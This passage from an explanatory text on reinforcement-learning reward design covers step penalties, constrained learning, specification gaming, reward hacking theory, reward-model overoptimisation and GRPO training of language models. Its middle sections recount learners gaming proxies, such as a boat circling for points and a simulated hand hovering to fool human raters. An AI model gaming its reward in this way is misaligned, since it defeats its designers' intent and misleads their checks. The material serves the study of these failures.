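so the best policy is to jump into the pit, and better exploration would only get the learner there sooner. To make the goal the better choice, the designer could lower the step penalty below 15/18, or about 0.83, or raise the cost of the pit above 8.

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works through a standard example on a grid of three rows and four columns. One exit pays 1 and another costs 1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise, so a robot that passes close to the bad exit may slip into it. The best policy depends on the reward for each ordinary step:

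| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Generally head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take a longer and safer route |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Avoid all risk, even if this means bumping into walls many times |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

In a task of fixed length, adding the same number to every step's reward raises every return equally, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the learner can affect when the attempt ends, the same change can reverse its behaviour. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and for which ending has a value of 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent ends its existence as soon as it can. If they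 lie between 0 and 1, ending is the worst possible outcome.

The effect also appears in practice, including in learners that imitate demonstrations by inferring a reward from them. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested a standard method of this type with rewards that were always positive, always negative, or able to take either sign. With positive rewards, the learner never learned the task and every attempt ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an attempt. Where there were several ways to end it, attempts got shorter but fewer succeeded. This kind of bias can also make a learner look better than it is, so *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes two tiny tasks that differ only in whether the reward for every step is 1 or −1. A learner that ends every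 attempt early does well only when the reward is −1.

Designers of simulated walking robots often stop an attempt when the robot falls. This saves computing time but gives a robot under heavy penalties a reason to fall. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes two remedies, a penalty for ending early and a bonus for every step before the end. It suggests using positive rewards by default when attempts can end early, which avoids having to tune either remedy. This is reasonable for a robot that should stay upright, but in a task with a goal, as in the last row of Gao's table, positive rewards can make the learner put off finishing.

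### When step penalties still lead to the goal

Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, considered robots near traps such as staircases, where reaching the goal matters more than speed. They proved that with a step penalty and no discounting, if any plan is certain to reach the goal, the best plan is too. With discounting, neither a step penalty nor a reward at the goal guarantees this.

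A robot that falls down the stairs never reaches the goal and receives a penalty of 1 at every time step. Without discounting, its total penalty is infinite, so even a tiny risk of falling is worse than any detour of finite length. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total penalty is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps and a route past the stairs takes 5. A successful trip of T steps costs 10(1 − 0.9^T), which is 8.8 for the safe route and 4.1 for the short one. If p is the chance of getting past the stairs, the short route has the lower average cost whenever

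$$p\times 0.9^{5}>0.9^{20}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>0.9^{15}\approx 0.21$$

The best plan is therefore to take the short route even if the robot falls 79% of the time. A discounted reward at the goal leads to the same comparison, because it also makes the value of a T-step trip proportional to 0.9^T.

The guarantee doesn't help a learner that jumps into the pit, because the pit ends the attempt and so stops the step penalties. If the learner had to stay in the pit and keep receiving step penalties, the goal would be the better choice again.

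### Learning not to try

A penalty for failure can stop a learner from practising a task it would eventually master. Suppose an attempt is worth 10 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and the learner can also decline, which is worth 0. A beginner succeeds 5% of the time, so an attempt is worth on average

$$0.05\times 10-0.95\times 1=-0.45$$

Declining is better until the success rate reaches 1/11, or about 9%. A learner that could reach 90% with practice may never get that far.

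A greedy learner with all its estimates at zero may quit after a single attempt. If it tries once and fails, which happens 95% of the time, its estimate for trying drops below zero and it declines from then on. If it chooses at random 10% of the time, it still makes an attempt at one opportunity in 20 and succeeds at about one in 400, so it learns very slowly. A policy-gradient learner loses its tendency to try gradually, so the outcome depends on whether its skill improves fast enough. (The same arithmetic applies to a language model that loses reward for wrong answers and can decline to answer.)

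The designer can avoid the problem by reducing the penalty for failure. At a 5% success rate, an attempt is still worth making if the penalty is below about 0.53. Starting with an easier task also works if it raises the success rate above 9%.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this kind of collapse the *inaction trap* and study it in language models that use tools, for example to run commands on a computer. Their training method compares several attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail and the designer penalizes forbidden actions, an attempt that did nothing gets the best score. When they used only a penalty to train a model to prove theorems, its success rate fell to zero in all three runs.

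Penalties worked much better alongside a reward for the final result. On a benchmark of real computer tasks, a small model trained only on results averaged 3.71 harmful actions per attempt, such as destructive file deletions. Adding a penalty reduced the average to 0.66. The penalty didn't make the model passive, since it issued about 13 productive commands per attempt instead of about 4. Its success rate was about 10%, compared with 12% without the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the model could barely do these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty would hold back a more capable one. On simpler, custom-built tasks, success stayed high while violations fell to nearly zero.

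Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, since a model can avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing. They also pair each penalty with a small reward for the correct action and show the model a few examples of it, because a model can't earn a reward for something it never does. In one of their tests, before changing a protected file, the model had to read another file and request access. If it skipped either step, the computer reported success but changed nothing. No method based on reward alone solved this task, because the model never happened to read the other file. After a single demonstration, it learned to solve the task every time.

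Penalties can teach an order of actions when mistakes are visible. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes an agent whenever an action produces a result it has already seen in the same attempt. If every action taken too early produces the same error message, every such mistake after the first is penalized, whichever action caused it. The agent therefore learns to avoid premature actions in general. By Li and Shi's standard this penalty is risky because an agent can avoid it by stopping at once, so the penalty must be paired with a strong enough reward for finishing.

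### Setting a limit instead of a price

All these penalties require the designer to decide how much reward a mistake is worth. Often it is easier to say how many mistakes are acceptable. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer keeps rewards and costs separate and sets a limit d on the average cost. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

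where J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected total cost. The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty, but it adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The learner maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,[\,J_C(\pi)-d\,]$$

and the program raises the weight λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for breaking the limit.

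Limiting the average number of failures, instead of penalizing each one, can keep a beginner with a 5% success rate practising. Suppose the designer rewards success with 10 and allows an average of 0.5 failures per opportunity. The learner can then try about 53% of the time. It can try more often as its skill improves, and once it succeeds half the time, it can try at every opportunity. At the start, the limit corresponds to a penalty of about 0.53 per failure, at which trying and declining are equally good. A badly chosen limit can still teach inaction, since a limit of zero failures would forbid trying altogether.

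### Why the price oscillates

A robot can take a shortcut, which earns a reward of 1 but scuffs the wall once, or a detour, which earns 0 and does no damage. It may average at most 0.3 scuffs per trip. The best allowed policy takes the shortcut on a random 30% of trips.

No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. The robot should always take the shortcut if the penalty for a scuff is less than 1, and never take it if the penalty is greater than 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two is equally good.

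Adjusting the penalty λ doesn't immediately solve this. Suppose the program changes λ by 0.1 times the difference between cost and limit, and the robot always adopts the best policy for the current λ. While λ is below 1, the robot takes every shortcut and λ rises by 0.07 per round. Once λ passes 1, the robot takes none and λ falls by 0.03 per round, so λ keeps rising and falling around 1. The robot takes shortcuts in 30% of the rounds, so its average cost over the whole run exactly matches the limit, but its policy in any given round is either over the limit or too cautious.

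Most of the older guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies from the training run, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. Using such a mixture means storing every policy and picking one at random, and the one picked may break the limit badly. In practice people use the final policy, which these guarantees don't cover. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) likewise argues that a theory of constrained learning should be about the final policy.

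One way to stop the oscillation is to add a small bonus for keeping the policy random. With a bonus of weight τ, the robot's best policy is to take the shortcut with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}}$$

The probability of taking the shortcut changes smoothly with the penalty instead of jumping from 1 to 0. With τ = 0.1, the penalty settles at about 1.08 and the robot takes the shortcut 30% of the time.

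Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use a different remedy, an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Because small violations add little penalty and large ones add much more, the robot does best by taking the shortcut only some of the time. With their update rule and a penalty parameter of 10, it takes the shortcut 40% of the time in the first round, then 35%, then 32.5%, and the excess over 30% keeps halving.

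Both papers prove that the final policy comes within a chosen error ε of the best return and of the limits. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of policy-gradient calculations they need is:

| Method | Calculations needed | Effect of halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times as many |
| Randomness bonus, one policy update per price change | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times as many |
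| The same, after a well-optimised first policy | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times as many |
| Randomness bonus, policy nearly optimised after each price change | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

The proofs for the randomness bonus also don't require that an attempt can start in any state, an assumption earlier work often needed. These rates are upper limits for learners that use tables or simple formulas, so they don't predict how quickly a neural network will learn.

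Engineers who train neural networks mostly treat the oscillation as a control problem. The standard rule responds to accumulated violations. In 2020, Adam Stooke and colleagues added terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast it is changing, and researchers were still refining such controllers in 2026. Lu and colleagues also tested the squared-penalty method on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and found that it performed about as well as heavily engineered methods that lack such guarantees.

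Even a policy that meets its limit may be unsafe, because the limit applies to an average. An average of 0.3 collisions per trip could mean one collision on 30% of trips or 30 collisions on 1% of them. The policy may also exceed the limit during training, because a penalty that rises only after violations can't prevent the first ones. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, an earlier set of test tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts out moving at random and could hit someone nearby.

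## Learners that converge on the wrong behaviour, 2016 to 2022

Limits and penalties help only if the designer measures the right thing. If the reward measures something else, improved learning can make behaviour worse, as it did in the two-button box with the faulty wire.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. It attributes this behaviour to mistakes in specifying the task, including the reward and the training environment, rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Unlike a learner that never opens the eight-button box, a learner that games its reward has learned successfully, judged by the reward it was given.

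The two failures look different during training. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports both among the rewards that Eureka's language model wrote for 20 tasks involving skilled handling of objects. With 21.2% of these rewards, the learner got no useful signal, and its reward and success rate both stayed near zero. With another 10.4%, it earned a high reward while failing the task.

### The boat race

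In the best-known case, OpenAI trained a learner to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

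The boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, one that isn't potential-based. The reward for the bicycle that rode in circles had the same flaw.

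### Other routes to the same failure

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of learners converging on the wrong behaviour by 2020, and the causes vary. In one task, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching it. The arm flipped the red block so that its bottom face was on top. To rule this out, the designer would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face, and that its bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block.

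In another case, the reward came from human feedback instead of a written formula. People watching through a camera trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked to them like a grasp.

A third learner, a simulated walking robot, hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of a bug in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are relevant to real machines, even though the real world has no simulator bugs. The underlying problem, they say, is a false assumption about the environment, and designers make those about the real world too. For example, the designer of a traffic system might assume without thinking about it that the routing software has no security holes.

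### Why a dense proxy can beat a correct reward

A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for what the designer wants. Designers often use one because the correct reward is too rare. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) first tried a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, the source of the Lego task. After a million steps, a standard algorithm had made no visible progress on stacking, even when the arm started with the brick in its gripper. Updating the networks more often solved this easier version, but for the full task they also designed rewards for partial progress.

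Such rewards can dominate learning even when they are too small to change the best policy. Suppose the original eight-button box gives food worth 1 for the right sequence and a crumb worth 0.01 for each press of button 3. Opening the box earns 1.01, while pressing button 3 eight times earns only 0.08. But a beginner pressing at random gets a crumb about once every eight presses and the food about once in 16.8 million attempts.

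For a policy-gradient learner making its first press, the average pull toward button 3 from the crumbs, and toward the correct first button from the food, are

$$0.01\times\tfrac18\times\tfrac78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{8^8}\times\tfrac78$$

The pull from the crumbs is about 21,000 times stronger than the pull from the food. The learner soon presses button 3 nearly every time, which makes the right sequence far rarer than under random pressing. The crumbs, which the designer may have added to help, have therefore made the food much harder to find.

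More exploration could eventually rescue this learner. It wouldn't have helped in the boat race, where circling really did earn more than finishing.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy on a proxy can make it worse on the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average returns of policy π under two different rewards. The rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

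$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is *unhackable* if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. It may still score two policies equally when one is truly better.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Consider two proxies, one that leaves out the kitchen and one that counts only the attic:

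| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy without the kitchen | Proxy with only the attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. The proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. A higher score on that proxy means at least one more clean room upstairs, which makes up for the loss even if the robot leaves the kitchen dirty.

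The proxy that leaves out the kitchen becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both the true reward and the proxy. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. When all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in many directions. For example, if the robot cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the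 kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.1. Unless such shifts always change the two rewards in the same proportion, some shift will raise one and lower the other.

Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, since small changes are still possible. But for a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a minor condition to the finite-list result and rederived the main theorem from a more general one, which also covers learners that plan using an inaccurate model of their environment. For these learners, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety.

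The theorem shows that a bad comparison exists, but not that training will ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. It starts from an ordinary base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts a result as hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the base policy. Suppose the base policy is to clean each room half the time, for a true reward of 1.5. The best policy for the proxy without the kitchen always cleans the attic and bedroom, so it earns a true reward of at least 2. The robot therefore isn't hacking under the looser definition, even though the proxy is hackable under the stricter one.

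### The point where more training starts to hurt

A proxy is often a good guide at first but becomes misleading later. This is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why this happens.

Suppose a robot has up to ten hours a day for sweeping and washing dishes. An hour of sweeping is really worth 3 and an hour of dishes 2, but the designer has accidentally swapped the two numbers in the proxy reward used for training. The robot starts out idle, and training always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

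| Stage of training | Hours sweeping | Hours washing | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten hours in use | 4 | 6 | 26 | 24 |
| End | 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Working scores higher than doing nothing under both the proxy and the true reward, so both rise until the robot has no spare time. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing sweeping with washing, which lowers the true reward.

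In any task with finitely many states and actions, the achievable action frequencies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves roughly in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a side, then slides along it. If the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, the true reward rises on the first stretch. Each time training hits another side and turns, the true reward may begin to fall.

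This leads to a stopping rule. The designer supplies an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at policy πᵢ if the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

Here ηᵢ is the list of action frequencies under πᵢ, and ‖R₁‖ is the size of the proxy reward, ignoring any part that can't affect how policies rank. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. When this ratio gets too small, some true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could be falling.

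For the cleaning robot, the angle is 22.6 degrees and the right side is about 1.39. The proxy rises by 3.61 per unit while the robot fills its free time, but by only 0.71 while it replaces sweeping with washing. The rule therefore stops training at the best point on the path, where the true reward is 24. If the proxy had been correct, the same rule would have lost the owner 4 points out of 30.

That cost can be considerable. Karwowski and colleagues tested about 30,000 combinations of small artificial tasks, randomly generated rewards and training settings. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also offers no protection if the true angle is larger than the designer thought. (Since the rewards were random, the 19.3% isn't an estimate of how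 often real designers' proxies fail.)

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a related alternative to early stopping, which is to train the learner to do well under the least favourable true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy.

### Sudden changes as learners become more capable

Krakovna and colleagues warned that a better learner may find a loophole that a worse one would miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this by building nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments and training neural networks of very different sizes on them.

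| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell with larger networks | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Riverraid*, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the learner controlled cars joining a highway. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size instead learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge.

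Suppose ten highway cars slow from 25 to 20 metres per second to let in one car travelling at 15. The average speed of all eleven cars is then 19.5. If the merging car stays parked instead and the others stay at 25, the average rises to 22.7, even though the parked car never reaches its destination.

Like larger networks, longer training and finer control could lower the true reward. In *Riverraid*, the true reward rose at first, then fell as training on one proxy continued. In the traffic task, letting the learner control acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. Checking beforehand that a proxy correlates with the true reward would not have prevented most of the failures, because they occurred despite a clear positive correlation.

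Some of these results count as failures only under a debatable choice of true reward. The larger network in the COVID-19 simulation kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because restrictions without visible illness are politically damaging. In the diabetes simulation, the larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment too expensive for a poorer patient. The traffic result is more convincing, since hardly anyone would want cars to wait on a ramp forever.

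Other evidence on abrupt changes is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in model size for language models in one training environment, but a 2022 experiment on learned rewards found no such effect.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

That experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studies *reward models*, neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use their scores as rewards when they train language models. Since human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the human and called its score the "gold" reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured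 how the gold score changed.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and for reinforcement learning, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

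where α and β depend on the proxy model. The α term gives the early improvement and the β term the later decline. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the whole improvement is gone, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

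Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length long after it has stopped being useful. Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus ordinary, independent noise, choosing high-scoring answers would bring less improvement than expected but would not make the answers worse.

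Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from its original policy as one with 1.2 billion, whereas Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks did more damage. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

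Later work supports the overall pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, for a broad class of answer-selection methods, the true reward can change direction at most once as optimisation increases.

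Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

A designer can therefore let K grow only about as fast as the logarithm of M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though these experiments also used a large reward model instead of people.

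### Are these just bugs?

There is a good deal of truth in the objection that most of these cases are ordinary programming mistakes, which someone can notice and correct by fixing the reward. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the boat from circling, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues built did no harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising a simplified stand-in for the real goal, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

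Designers already test and fix their rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had arrived at their rewards for self-driving cars. The researchers described the process for eight publications, and in all eight they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

But designers test a reward only in the situations they have in mind, and the learner later meets others, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Choosing the tests that look hardest doesn't solve this. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles exposed a faulty driving reward. Given the abrupt shifts in the traffic simulation, a reward that passes every test with a small network may also fail with a larger one.

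The score used to recognise bad behaviour in testing may also be faulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems in which a language model repeatedly writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises it. Additional rounds brought diminishing returns. On tasks where a humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 trained policies got at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, who had also written the paper, but a simple check supports their judgement. A hand-written program that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well as the trained policies. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward while at one point pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters could not see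 this force in the videos they judged.

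## Language models trained on checkable answers, 2024 to 2026

A reward model can become misleading as training goes on because it only estimates what people would prefer. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead, by comparing a maths result with the known answer or running code against a set of tests. Since 2024, developers have trained language models on large collections of such problems, usually with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a method they call *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. It has the same difficulty as the eight-button box, since a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

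### Comparing answers to the same problem

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each choice of a token is an action, and the state is the problem plus everything written so far. The model's choices are not random when trial-and-error learning begins, because it has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text.

The standard training algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. The model writes a group of G answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each one a reward. The *advantage* of answer i is

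$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where rᵢ is that answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare results, as these figures for a group of 16 show:

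| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

GRPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, write the quantity to maximise for each token as

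$$\min\{\rho\,\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\}$$

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the model gains nothing by making a token of a good answer more than 20% likelier before it writes new answers.

The public landmark for this kind of training was DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, with rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write long chains of reasoning, although no reward was attached to the individual steps. (R1 itself had additional training on written examples.)

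### When a whole group fails

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and the update is zero. With a success rate of p, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is about 15% when p is 1% and 1.6% when p is 0.1%. Problems that are too easy have the same defect. When p is 99%, about 85% of groups contain only right answers, so their updates are also zero.

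Some training runs also penalize the model for moving away from its original version. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) points out that this penalty dominates the update for a failed group, so the update only pushes the model back toward that original version.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps generating new ones until the batch is full, so that uninformative groups don't dilute the update. But at a success rate of 0.1%, it has to generate about 63 groups, or 1,000 answers, to find one usable group, and if the model never succeeds, it discards every group.

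A problem's difficulty depends on the model that attempts it. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 15,470 problems that one OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, did not solve every time, and gave them to another, gpt-oss-120b. Almost a third of the problems changed category (never solved, sometimes solved or always solved). Difficulty also depends on the length limit for answers, because an answer cut off at the limit counts as a failure even if the model was on its way to the solution.

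### Adding easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, looked for ways to train a model on a task it never solves. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten, and has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba.

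A plain variant of GRPO stayed at zero, as expected. So did three more elaborate methods:

- VinePPO gives each step of an answer its own credit. It has the model finish the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, and compares the success rates. Here every continuation failed, so all the differences were zero.
- Progress rewards do the same with a second model finishing the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helpers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and more than half of the steps or thereabouts then got some credit. The learner still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the helpers' way of solving the task was too different from the learner's.
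- Best-of-N training rewards the model for getting at least one answer right out of several, in the hope of making its answers more varied. It didn't lead to a single success.

All four methods worked on a much smaller graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time, but none of them could produce a first success when the model started with none.

The plain algorithm did solve the problem when trained on an equal mix of the large graphs and smaller ones with five branches of length five. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones; much of what it learned therefore carried over before it had earned any reward on them.

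Some easy graphs did not help the model solve hard ones. When the easy graphs had two branches of length five, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. When they had five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half. Including all three kinds of easy graph worked, which is useful when a designer can't tell in advance which kind will help. The experiments cover only one task and one small model, and the method requires the model to have some success on the easy problems.

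### Which mixtures let learning advance

Two theoretical papers from 2026 explain why easier problems help. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with two chains of n points each. The model receives all the links and a starting point, and has to output the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write other points on the way, and the attempt stops when it writes the end of either chain.

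Rewards are common in this task because a model that moves at random finishes at the right end about half the time. But on a long chain, its chance of success hardly depends on any single step. The reward is therefore almost non-contingent, like the food the pigeon received regardless of what it did.

Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, assuming that it starts with a slight bias towards moving forward along the chain. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to walk the chain step by step in a time that grows no faster than n². It can then also do so from starting points far from the end. If every training example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

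They then trained a larger Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, on systems of equations in which each variable may depend on several others. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of the training problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

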